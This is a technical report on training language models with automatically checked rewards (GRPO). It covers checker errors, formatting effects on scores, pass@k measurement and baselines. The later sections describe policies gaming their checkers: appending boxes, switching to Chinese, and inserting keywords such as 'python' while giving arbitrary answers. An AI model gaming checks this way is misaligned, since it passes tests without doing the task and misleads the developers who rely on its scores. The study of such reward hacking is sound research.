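# Check-gaming and clipping artifacts in training on verifiable rewards

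## What does training on a pass-or-fail check reward?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, such as sums, programs with tests, and formal proofs. The model writes several attempts at each problem, a checker (a program, sometimes another model) passes or fails each one, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make responses like the passing ones more likely. Developers use RLVR mainly to build reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They also tend to evaluate the trained model with the same kind of check, but its score can rise without the model getting better at the task.

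The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published recipe for turning a raw language model into an assistant. Until then, developers had mostly scored responses with a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict which responses people would prefer. *Tulu 3* replaced that network with a short function that returned 10 points for a correct response and 0 for anything else. The roughly 30,000 prompts came from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems) and a set of instructions with checkable constraints. The 8-billion-parameter model improved modestly, from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH. The method became popular because of a result in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which the Chinese company DeepSeek published two months after *Tulu 3*. Reinforcement learning alone, with no human-written solutions to imitate, raised a model's score from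 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

DeepSeek preferred rules because its researchers had observed that learned reward models are susceptible to reward hacking in long training runs, where the model in training finds responses that score well but are not good. A fixed rule looked safer, and some writers said so with little hedging. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, cite a paper that calls exact answer matching unhackable and an earlier survey that presents RLVR as effectively ending reward hacking, because a model cannot trick a compiler. Even if that is true, a compiler establishes only that a program compiles, and somebody still has to write a test for whether the program does what the user wanted. *Tulu 3* had already reported overoptimisation, with the average score across benchmarks typically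 falling as the team weakened the penalty that holds the model near its starting point.

### One step of training

Suppose a prompt asks for the average speed, in kilometres per hour, of a train that covers 180 kilometres in two and a half hours, and tells the model to reason first and then put its final answer in a box. The reference answer in the dataset is 72. The policy (the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses) generates a group of eight responses, called rollouts, which differ because each is sampled at random. Eight is a realistic group size. Wolfe's online guide to the method, *GRPO++*, gives it as the setting for the open model Olmo 3, and *DeepSeek-R1* used 16.

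The checker first extracts an answer from each rollout, by looking for the box or, as in the GSM8K runs of *Tulu 3*, by taking the final number in the text. It then compares the extract with 72. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. The working above the box counts for nothing. (DeepSeek added a second reward, of equal weight, for putting the reasoning between prescribed tags, so part of its signal concerned form from the start.)

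Suppose two of the eight pass. The optimiser has to turn those eight marks into a direction of change, and the usual tool is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) calls the dominant algorithm for RLVR. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains an extra network of about the policy's own size to estimate how well a response should do. GRPO drops that network and scores each rollout against the others in its group. The advantage of rollout *i* in a group of *G*, with rewards *r*, is

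$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

With two rewards of 1 and six of 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each passing response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failing one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. Training raises the probability of the two passing responses and lowers the probability of the six failing ones, with each failing response weighted a third as heavily as each passing one.

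The scale of the reward cancels out of this formula, so giving 10 points for a pass has the same effect as giving 1. But a pass earns a larger advantage when passes are rarer in its group. A lone pass among eight responses gets +2.65, while each pass in a group with seven passes gets only +0.38. Training therefore reinforces a response most strongly when it is the only one in its group that the checker accepts, which is useful if the checker is right and harmful if it is wrong. When all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no training signal. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) addresses problems on which every rollout fails, which it places at the limit of what a model can do and from which standard GRPO gets almost no gradient.

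The advantages then enter the objective that the optimiser maximises. In the per-token form of *DeepSeekMath* it reads

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big(\min\big(w_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(w_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big)\right]$$

θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters and 𝔼 for the average over prompts and sampled groups. The *i*-th rollout is *y*ᵢ, |*y*ᵢ| is its length in tokens (word fragments), and *t* is a token's position. The probability ratio *w* is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it, so a token whose probability rises from 0.20 to 0.22 has a ratio of 1.1. The clip function keeps that ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, with ε at 0.2 in the PPO runs of *Tulu 3*, and the minimum takes the less favourable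 of the clipped and unclipped terms. Clipping limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the policy. It also has side effects, which are clearest when the reward carries no information. The last term, with weight β, penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has drifted from a reference model, usually the one at the start of training. Wolfe notes that developers of reasoning models frequently leave this term out.

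The advantage in the formula has no index *t*, so every token of a passing rollout gets the same +1.73, whether it belongs to the division that solved the problem, a pleasantry at the start, a wrong turn that the model later corrected, or the box around the answer. Over many prompts, the effects on tokens that only happen to appear in passing rollouts should roughly cancel, so training rewards whatever raises the chance of a pass. Whether that is the same as solving the problem depends on the checker.

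### What a checker can get wrong

Gupta and Joshi sort checkers into three families by what each compares a response with. An answer checker extracts the final answer and tests whether it equals the reference, using string rules, numerical tolerance or symbolic algebra. An execution-based checker runs a program on a suite of tests, or runs a proof through a proof assistant such as Lean. A model judge is a language model that compares the response with a reference and gives a verdict. Developers use model judges largely because string rules are brittle, and a crude rule will treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers.

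Each family of checks can pass a wrong answer. Tests cover only some of the possible inputs. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark of 164 hand-written programming problems with an average of 7.7 tests each, and a program can pass all the tests for a problem and still fail on another input. Lean's kernel is very strict, but it certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may misstate the problem. A language model used as a judge can make the same kinds of mistakes as any other language model.

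The intended reward is 1 when a response does what the designer wanted, while the emitted reward is the number the checker returns. A false positive is a wrong response that passes, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong responses that pass. A false negative is a right response that fails, and the false-negative rate is the share of right responses that fail. For example, a correct rollout that boxes "72 km/h" and fails a strict string comparison with "72" is a false negative. A rollout that reaches 72 through two errors that cancel is a false positive if the designer wanted sound reasoning, but not if the designer cared only about the answer. Gupta and Joshi point out that the intended reward is itself a choice.

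The share of passes that are mistakes depends on the model's success rate as well as the checker's error rates. For example, a checker might have a false-positive rate of 2% and a false-negative rate of 10% (invented numbers; measured rates vary enormously between checkers). On problems that the model gets right 20% of the time, 1,000 rollouts contain 200 right responses and 800 wrong ones. The checker passes 180 of the right responses and 16 of the wrong ones, so about 8% of the passes are mistakes. On harder problems that the model gets right 1% of the time, the same checker passes 9 right responses and about 20 wrong ones, so more than two-thirds of the passes are mistakes. As the arithmetic above showed, GRPO reinforces these rare passes most strongly.

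Random errors in the check shrink the average reward gap between right and wrong responses from 1 to 1 minus the sum of the two error rates (0.88 in the invented case), but right responses still earn more on average. An exploitable false positive, by contrast, has a trigger, such as a phrase or a format, that the policy already produces often enough for training to reinforce. As training reinforces the trigger, the error becomes more frequent.

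### What would count as getting better

If a model's accuracy rises from 30% to 60%, it may have learned to solve new problems, or it may have become more consistent on problems it already solved occasionally. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, calling the first "capability expansion" and the second "efficiency improvement". The model may also be reaching the same answers as before and presenting them better, for instance by leaving the units out of the answer box. This report counts the first two as gains in capability because the model does the intended task more often in both cases, but it does not count better presentation alone, though that may be useful.

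The standard way to separate reach from reliability is to vary the number of tries. Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled response is right, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* is right. For a problem with success probability *p*, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At *p* = 0.25, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@8 is already 0.90. Nobody observes *p* directly, so Chen and colleagues draw *n* samples, count the *c* right ones and compute

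$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

which is one minus the chance that *k* samples picked from the *n* include no right one. For two right out of eight and *k* = 4 this gives 1 − 15/70 = 0.79. (Putting *c*/*n* into the simpler formula gives 0.68, and their paper shows that this shortcut is biased.) The gap between one try and many can be huge. Their code model Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred.

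The two measures can also move in opposite directions. For example, a model might solve one of a benchmark's two problems half the time and the other 2% of the time, which gives a pass@1 of 26% and a pass@100 of 93%. If training makes it always solve the first and never the second, pass@1 rises to 50% and pass@100 falls to 50%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) makes the general claim that RLVR helps where the model's most common response is right and harms where the right response is present but rare.

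*DeepSeekMath* reported in 2024 that reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of a majority vote over many samples but did not improve pass@k. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, then compared trained models with their base models across mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models did better at small *k*, but the base models overtook them at large *k*. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9% at *k* = 128. Because a model given that many tries might guess the right answer by luck, the team read the working behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models could solve. They found at least one sound derivation for 24 of the base model's 25. They concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach but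 adds no new ones.

That conclusion is probably too strong, because a fall in the total number of solvable problems can hide real gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, observe that a problem with one pass in eight rollouts already has an estimated pass@256 of almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem cannot meaningfully raise the estimate, but it keeps concentrating the policy on favoured responses, which hurts performance on other problems. In their runs on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, the trained model solved a fair number of problems that the base model had failed in all 256 tries, but lost the ability to solve a larger number. When they trained only on problems with no observed success, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Some of the gains may be luck, since a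 model that succeeds on average once in 500 tries will fail all 256 tries about 60% of the time, but luck does not easily explain the result of the restricted training.

Research on tool use gives slightly more evidence that training can enable a model to solve problems its base model can't. Zhai and colleagues trained a model to answer questions that need two searches, where the second depends on the result of the first. On 100 questions, with 64 tries at each, the trained model solved five that the base model never solved and failed one that the base model did solve. The study is small, and a net gain of four questions is weak evidence.

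The line between reach and reliability is less sharp than the definitions suggest. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives the example of a five-step task where training lifts the success rate on each step from 0.3 to 0.7, which raises success on the whole task from 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024 to 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168. This would look like a new ability to someone who samples the model 20 times but like better reliability to someone who samples it 2,000 times, so any claim about reach needs to state the number of tries.

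Pass@k doesn't protect against a bad checker, because it counts whatever the checker passes. A score can rise in three ways without any gain in capability. The policy may learn to write its answers in a form the checker can read, which removes false negatives without improving the mathematics. It may learn check-gaming, a form of reward hacking in which it produces wrong responses that the checker accepts or finds a shortcut that passes the test without doing the task. Or the optimiser's clipping rule may strengthen habits the model had before training. If those habits happen to go with right answers, the score can rise even if the reward is unrelated to correctness.

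## How much of a gain comes from the form of the answer?

An answer checker has to find the final answer in the model's working and convert it to a standard form, and a failure at either step can make it mark a correct answer wrong. This can have a large effect on scores when training starts from a base model, which has been trained only to continue text and doesn't consistently put its answers in boxes.

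### From a response to a mark

*xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) divides the checker's job into extracting the final answer and testing whether it is equivalent to the reference, which includes normalisation (conversion to a standard form). Suppose a response to the train problem from the previous section, whose reference answer is 72, ends with `\boxed{72\text{ km/h}}`. The command `\boxed{}` draws a frame around an expression in LaTeX, a typesetting language used for mathematics. The checker finds the command and copies what is between the braces. If the model wrote its answer in an ordinary sentence instead, a strict checker extracts nothing and fails the response. A checker that falls back on the last number in the text extracts 72 from "72 km/h", but it extracts 20 from the equally correct "72 km/h, or 20 m/s".

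The checker then normalises the answer by repairing small errors such as a missing brace, rewriting different notations for the same expression in one style, simplifying the algebra and handling units. In the train example, it needs a rule that deletes "km/h" to leave 72.

The comparison itself can be more or less tolerant. A string comparison treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers, but a numerical comparison evaluates both to 0.5 and treats them as equal. A symbolic comparison checks whether the difference between two expressions simplifies to zero, so it also works for expressions with variables, such as (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1. Some checkers try all three in turn.

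Even then some right answers fail, because whether they match the reference depends on the question. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a problem that asks for an angle, where the reference is π/4 and the model answered 45°. If a rule strips the degree sign as a unit, the checker compares 45 with 0.785. In another example, the reference is a binomial coefficient, written as a C with an n below and a 4 above, and the model wrote it out as n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24. A parser can easily read that C as a variable raised to the fourth power.

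### What readability does to a score

As an invented example, suppose a model solves 70% of a benchmark's problems but presents only 60% of its answers in a form the checker can parse. If correctness and format are independent and the checker passes no wrong answers, the model scores 0.70 × 0.60 = 42%. If training then raises the parseable share to 98%, the score rises by 26.6 points to 0.70 × 0.98 = 68.6%, even though the model still solves only 70% of the problems.

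Real runs will usually mix the two effects. If the share of problems solved also rises from 70% to 74%, the final score is 72.5%, a total gain of 30.5 points. Only 2 to 4 of those points come from better mathematics, depending on whether one multiplies the 4-point rise in problems solved by the old readable share or the new one.

The share of answers the checker can read at the start of training limits how much better formatting can raise the score. Formatting can multiply the score by at most 1.67 if the model starts at 60%, and by only about 1.05 if it starts at 95%. So formatting matters most early in a run and in models with no earlier training in following instructions. It can't explain a score that keeps rising after nearly every answer is readable.

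GRPO can train the form of an answer even on problems that the model has already mastered. A perfect checker would pass all eight rollouts on such a problem, so the prompt would have no effect. But if the checker reads only boxed answers and three of the eight rollouts leave theirs outside the box, those three get an advantage of −1.29 and the other five get +0.77. The box is the only systematic difference between the two groups, so this prompt trains the model to box its answers.

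Poor formatting also looks like unreliability when researchers vary the number of tries. A model that always solves a problem but presents the answer in a readable format only 60% of the time has a pass@1 of 0.60 and a pass@8 of 0.999. Training that fixes the format will raise pass@1 to 1 and barely change pass@8. Better reliability, better formatting, or both would therefore explain why base models catch up with trained models when both get many tries, and the pass@k curves alone can't distinguish these explanations.

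### How often right answers fail

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested checkers without using any model outputs. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways guaranteed to preserve their value, such as adding a full stop or changing a fraction to a decimal. Any rejection of a rewrite is therefore a false negative, and nobody has to judge it. Xin tested four checkers, including two settings of Math-Verify, a widely used Hugging Face library. Each was scored only on the kinds of rewrite it is supposed to handle.

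| Checker | Rewrites accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from the DeepSeekMath line | 95.2% | Whitespace and punctuation (50.3% of failures) |
| Cascade of string, numerical and symbolic tests | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions (52.0%) |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% | Whitespace and punctuation (93.0%) |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | Whitespace and punctuation (74.1%) |

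The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. The cascade never rejected a right answer that it processed, and all its failures were crashes. When Xin put the answer in a box, acceptance ranged from 0% to 75.1%. The audit does not count those rejections as defects, since some of the checkers are not advertised as extracting boxed answers, but a researcher who uses such a checker with a prompt that asks for a box will still get a very low score.

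These percentages are not error rates on real responses, because models do not produce the variants at equal rates, as Xin acknowledges. Whitespace and punctuation account for 93% of the default setting's failures partly because they account for half of its tests (15,704 of 31,266). The default setting rejected 37.2% of the whitespace and punctuation rewrites, about the same as for rewritten sets (37.5%). Xin did not measure the effect on any model's score. The audit does establish that checkers a paper might describe in identical words can give the same answers very different marks.

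Huang and colleagues sampled 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics datasets, collected two responses to each from several models, and had GPT-4o label every response as right or wrong. On 1,000 examples, its labels agreed closely with those of human annotators. They then measured recall, the share of right responses that pass, for three rule-based checkers on answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Recall was between 0.92 and 0.95 on the MATH dataset and between 0.78 and 0.88 on Skywork-OR1, a harder collection. On a dataset that covers physics, finance and other subjects outside mathematics, recall was 0.35, 0.47 and 0.58, so two of the checkers rejected more than half of the right answers. Precision, the share of passing responses that are right, was at least 0.98 throughout.

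Huang and colleagues also found lower recall on answers from stronger models. They suggest that the problems only a strong model can solve tend to have complicated answers, which the rules wrongly reject. Formatting can therefore also hide progress, because as a policy starts to solve harder problems, a growing share of its new correct solutions may fail the check.

Graders used for evaluation vary at least as much as those used for training. Chen, Yu and colleagues ran six evaluation frameworks on the same set of hand-labelled responses. On mathematics questions, the frameworks agreed with the human labels between 28% and 87% of the time. The set was deliberately difficult, with long reasoning and varied answer formats, so a routine benchmark would probably show a narrower range. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar finding from *Tulu 3*, that changing only how answers are extracted could move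 MATH scores by up to 10 points. *Tulu 3* reports a total RLVR gain on MATH of 1.7 points for its 8-billion-parameter model.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer each of the more than 250,000 problems in the Big-Math collection four times. They marked the responses with Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker common in RLVR software. It rejected about 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer. Two language models reviewed these rejections, and both judged 87,000 of the responses (38.5%) to be correct. The researchers checked 200 of those 87,000 by hand and disagreed with the models on one.

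The wrongly rejected responses were 38.5% of all rejected responses and under 9% of the more than one million responses in total. The paper's abstract mistakenly says they were over 38% of all the model's responses. The most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and then by differences in notation, such as an interval in one and a pair of inequalities in the other. All of these responses already had a box, so teaching a model to use boxes would not have fixed any of them.

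### What happens when the checker is repaired

A right answer that fails the check gets a negative advantage if another answer in its group passes. If none passes, the prompt provides no training signal. Xu and colleagues saw both effects when training two 7-billion-parameter models on 5,000 hard problems. On average, about 20% of rollouts were false negatives. Early in training, Prime Verifier found no right answer for 50% of the prompts, while the language-model reviewers found none for 35%. The run was therefore wasting about 15% of its prompts, and these were difficult ones that the models could have learned the most from.

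Their fix is TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that rechecks each response the rules reject. It adds about 6% overhead to training. Across four benchmarks, it raised the average score from 51.8% to 54.5% for the general model, Qwen2.5-7B, and from 57.2% to 60.0% for the mathematical model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

Most of that improvement comes from one benchmark, HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems the team chose because their answers are hard to check. The general model's score on it rose from 58.6% to 68.7%. On the other three benchmarks, the general model's average rose by only 0.2 points and the mathematical model's by 1.6. The team also trained on problems where false negatives were known to occur, which favours the repair. But they graded HardVerify-Math with a language model rather than rules, so the 10-point gain can't simply reflect a better match to a rigid format. Plausibly, the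 unrepaired checker had been penalising correct answers of the kinds this benchmark contains.

Huang and colleagues used a similar two-stage design and raised the average over six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3%, though training took about a quarter longer. On the dataset from outside mathematics, where rules miss far more right answers, replacing the rules with a two-stage checker raised the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, by 3.6 points. xVerify, a checking model trained by Chen, Yu and colleagues, classifies answers far more accurately than Math-Verify, but Gupta and Joshi report that using it as a reward improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

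*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) helps explain why these results differ. It compares training with rule-based and model-based rewards, and finds that a strong model-based checker matters most when the answers are hard to check. The checker matters less on DeepScaleR, a dataset of competition problems, many with plain numerical answers. But the difficulty of checking can't be the whole explanation, because Huang and colleagues got their 2.3 points on the same dataset.

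Gains of one to three points are modest given how many correct answers the rules reject, probably in part because policies adapt to their checker. Gupta and Joshi mention policies that learned to append a `\boxed{}` to pass Math-Verify, and others that switched to Chinese to get past a checker that rejected answers in English. Once a policy has found a form that passes, a more tolerant checker has fewer errors to correct.

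### The prompt given to the untrained model

Every reported gain is a difference between two scores, and the lower one depends heavily on the template, the fixed text that surrounds the question in a prompt. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH. The model scored 0.0% with a template from DeepSeek's R1 work, which describes a conversation between a user and an assistant and asks for the reasoning and the answer in separate tags. It scored 50.6% with a template from Qwen, the model's developer, which asks for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer. It scored 61.6% with four worked examples in the prompt, and 69.0% with only the question.

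They then trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from three of these starting points. Before training, its average over five benchmarks was 7.9% with the R1 template, 24.2% with the Qwen template and 33.1% with the bare question. After training on a suitable set of problems, all three versions reached about 40%. The reported gain could therefore be 32 points with the R1 template but only 7 with the bare question, even though the trained models are about equally good.

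Liu and colleagues conclude that a badly matched template destroys ability that training then rebuilds, and that researchers should be more conservative about claiming huge gains from reinforcement learning. Another of their results supports this. With the Qwen template, training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, gave the best final performance and nearly doubled accuracy on much harder benchmarks. Such problems are unlikely to teach competition mathematics, so the training must mostly have strengthened abilities the model already had. With the R1 template, by contrast, training on narrow sets of problems made performance level off lower.

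The template affects more than whether answers can be read, because a bad template can also stop a model from attempting the problem properly. The effect varies between model families. The Llama and DeepSeek base models were more likely to answer the question with a template than without one, and only the Qwen2.5 models did best on the bare question. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers had trained the models on questions and answers joined together. If so, the 32-point and 7-point figures come from an unusual family, although much published RLVR research relies on it.

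### Measuring the contribution of form

The easiest test uses only the run's logs. For each checkpoint, researchers can plot the share of responses from which the checker extracts an answer and the accuracy among those responses. In the invented example, the share rises from 60% to 98% while the accuracy stays at 70%, which would mean the gain came from formatting. Xin recommends recording crashes separately from rejections because they have different causes and need different fixes.

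These curves have two limitations. An answer can be extractable and still fail the comparison, as the 87,000 boxed answers in Xu and colleagues' audit did. A response may also lack a box because the model ran out of space on a hard problem, which is a real failure. Leaving such responses out makes the early model look better than it was, so the real gain looks smaller.

A second test is to keep the outputs from before and after training and regrade both sets with a more lenient grader. Rule-based checkers pass very few wrong answers in mathematics, so regrading only the rejected answers is usually enough. If a 27-point gain under the original checker falls to 2 points under the lenient one, then 25 of those points came from the form of the answers. The result depends on the second grader's accuracy, so people should check a sample of its verdicts, as Xu and colleagues did. Lenient graders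 can accept wrong answers. Language models used as graders can pass very strange answers, and the cascade in Xin's audit, which allowed a relative difference of one part in 10,000, accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more.

A fair comparison also needs a stronger baseline, because regrading can't recover an answer that the untrained model would have given to a better prompt. Building one means trying several templates and a few worked examples on the untrained model, choosing the best prompt on a separate set of problems, and reporting its score beside the usual one. A single few-shot baseline isn't enough, since for Qwen2.5-Math-7B it would have been 7 points too low on MATH500. The trained model should get the same search, because its training template may not be its best one.

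The most direct control is a second training run with the same model, problems, optimiser and number of steps, in which the reward depends only on form. A response earns 1 if it contains a `\boxed{}` and 0 if it doesn't, whatever is in the box. This reward carries no information about which answers are right, so only the ordinary run's gain beyond the control's can be credited to the correctness signal. In the invented example, a control that raised the readable share to 98% would score 68.6%, which leaves 3.9 points of the ordinary run's 30.5-point gain to attribute to correctness.

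The format-only control can overstate how much formatting contributes, because training may also change how the model reasons. *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a May 2025 post in the Interconnects newsletter, reports early figures for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. A format-only reward added 19.8 points and a true reward added 24.6, but random rewards added 15.8, so something besides boxing contributed to the gains. The control can also understate the contribution of formatting, since a reward for the box alone teaches nothing about units or notation and doesn't stop the model from boxing a careless guess. The reward also stops providing a training signal once every rollout has a box.

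Of these tests, the lenient regrade is probably the most useful for the effort, because it needs no new training and works on any run with saved outputs. Gupta and Joshi's proposed reporting standard would make the other tests routine too. Under it, researchers would state the checker's version and extraction settings, name the evaluation grader separately, and report the rate of invalid responses and a baseline trained on format alone.

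### Is reliable formatting a gain in itself?

A model that states its answer clearly is still arguably better than one that doesn't. In the invented example, software that reads the box gets 68.6 usable right answers per hundred problems, up from 42. If the prompt asked for a box, omitting it is a failure to follow instructions, and a user may reasonably care more about that than about a few points of mathematical ability.

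This is a good argument for doing the training, but it doesn't support a claim that the model reasons better. The habit is also less valuable than it looks. A better prompt or a more tolerant parser often provides the same benefit without any training, and the habit may suit only one checker, since the checkers in Xin's audit accepted anywhere from none to three-quarters of boxed answers.

Training only on problems that simple rules can check may also make a model worse at problems that are harder to check. When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on easily checked problems from DeepScaleR, it did about as well on MATH as the model trained on Big-Math with the same rule-based checker (72.6% against 72.4%). On HardVerify-Math it scored 53.0% against 58.6%, and the model trained with the repaired checker scored 68.7%. A developer who looked only at MATH would have missed the difference. The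 training problems also differed, so the checker is not the only possible cause.

The share of published gains that comes from formatting depends on the scale of the run. According to Interconnects, a large portion of small, open RLVR research is to some extent about formatting, but much larger runs should teach new behaviour. The gain from formatting is also limited, because once a model has learned to put its answers in a box, it can't gain again from learning to do so. In a short run on a base model with a poorly matched template, form and prompting could easily account for most of the reported gain, but in a long run on a model that already answers in the required format, they can account for very little.

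## When does training find the wrong answers that a checker accepts?

Training mostly loses information when a checker rejects right answers because of their form, but it may teach the model to produce wrong answers when the checker accepts them. Whether that happens depends largely on whether the error is random or systematic. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is right. The probability of a systematic error also depends on something else about the response or the problem, such as a keyword, a format or how close the answer is to the right one. A model can learn to exploit a systematic error, for example by including the keyword, but not a random one.

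### Random errors and the signal that survives them

Two numbers describe a checker whose errors are random, its false-positive rate ρ⁺ and its false-negative rate ρ⁻. A right response earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺, so the gap between them is

$$J = 1-\rho^{+}-\rho^{-}$$

Statisticians call this quantity Youden's index. For the invented checker in the first section, it is 0.88.

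GRPO divides the gap, J, by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, σ, so the average advantage of right responses is J/σ higher than that of wrong ones. Suppose the policy solves a problem half the time. With a perfect checker, J is 1 and σ is 0.5, so the difference is 2. If 20% of the wrong responses pass and 20% of the right ones fail, σ is still 0.5 but J is 0.6, so the difference is 1.2. The update points in the same direction but is 60% as strong.

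Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extend this reasoning from one update to a whole run. In their simplest model, the policy produces either a right or a wrong solution to a prompt, with probability *p* of a wrong one. They work out the average effect of many small GRPO updates, leaving out clipping and the penalty for drifting from the reference model:

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^{2}(1-p)^{2}$$

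Here η is the learning rate. Everything to the right of the minus sign except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether wrong solutions spread. They gradually disappear if J is positive and take over if it is negative. If J is zero, the policy drifts without systematic improvement. This applies only if the policy sometimes gets the problem right, because at *p* = 1 there are no correct solutions to reinforce.

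In this model, therefore, random noise with a positive J changes how fast the policy learns, sometimes by a lot, but not where it ends up. Without false negatives, the probability of a wrong solution eventually falls as the inverse square of training time, because σ shrinks toward zero as nearly everything passes, and dividing by σ magnifies the few remaining failures. False negatives keep σ above zero, so the probability falls only as the inverse of training time.

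Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs while corrupting the test results at different rates. As predicted, accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. It is harder to confirm that noisy and clean runs end at the same level, because real runs stop early. The kind of error also matters, even at the same J. Gupta and Joshi report that in these experiments, with J at 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with no errors.

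Tolerance for noise also varies by model. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with rewards inverted on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% on clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were inverted, although J was 0.4, for which the formula predicts only slower learning.

### Errors that a response can trigger

The formula takes the two error rates as given. Rad and colleagues allow them to change over time, but when the error is systematic, the policy itself changes them. In an invented example, a checker passes every response that contains a certain phrase. The phrase appears in 1% of both right and wrong responses, and the model solves 20% of the problems. The false-positive rate is 1%, so J is 0.99 and the checker looks excellent. But responses with the phrase always pass, while the others pass 20% of the time. Training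 therefore reinforces the phrase, and as it spreads, the false-positive rate approaches 1 and J approaches zero.

This checker never rejects a right answer, so J can't go below zero. According to the formula, learning stops in the worst case. But Egashira and colleagues showed that a flaw of this kind can destroy the ability the model started with.

They used sums of several decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, from Reasoning Gym, a problem-generating library. A program can compute the true answer to each sum, so they could record both the true and the corrupted reward for every rollout. They trained two base models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, for up to 500 steps, with four rollouts for each of 64 new problems per step. They set the difficulty so that both models began at a true reward of about 0.2 and reached about 0.9 with a correct checker. Then they introduced one kind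 of error at a time and tested the trained models on 500 new problems.

| Checker used in training | Pass@1, Qwen3-1.7B | Pass@1, OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Untrained model) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Correct | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Fails right answers that use a common LaTeX marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
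| Passes answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and the formatting rule mainly delayed learning, though OLMo still ended well short of its clean score when the checker rejected half of its right answers. Errors that a response could trigger did much more damage. When the checker accepted approximate answers, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every rollout then passed, so the advantages vanished and learning stalled, which Egashira and colleagues call a plateau.

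The two keywords led to very different results because each came with its own way of answering. A model rewarded for "Certainly" opened with that word and then did mostly correct arithmetic. For Qwen, its pass@16 was 90.0%, against 91.0% after clean training, so it mainly lacked reliability. A model rewarded for "python" wrote Python-like code and then gave an arbitrary number as the supposed output. Its pass@16 was 4.0%, far below the untrained model's 86.2%. The pattern was the same across three random seeds, with two other training algorithms, and on a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

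The same flaw can be harmless when training a different model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so it never received the false reward and learned about as well as it did with a correct checker.

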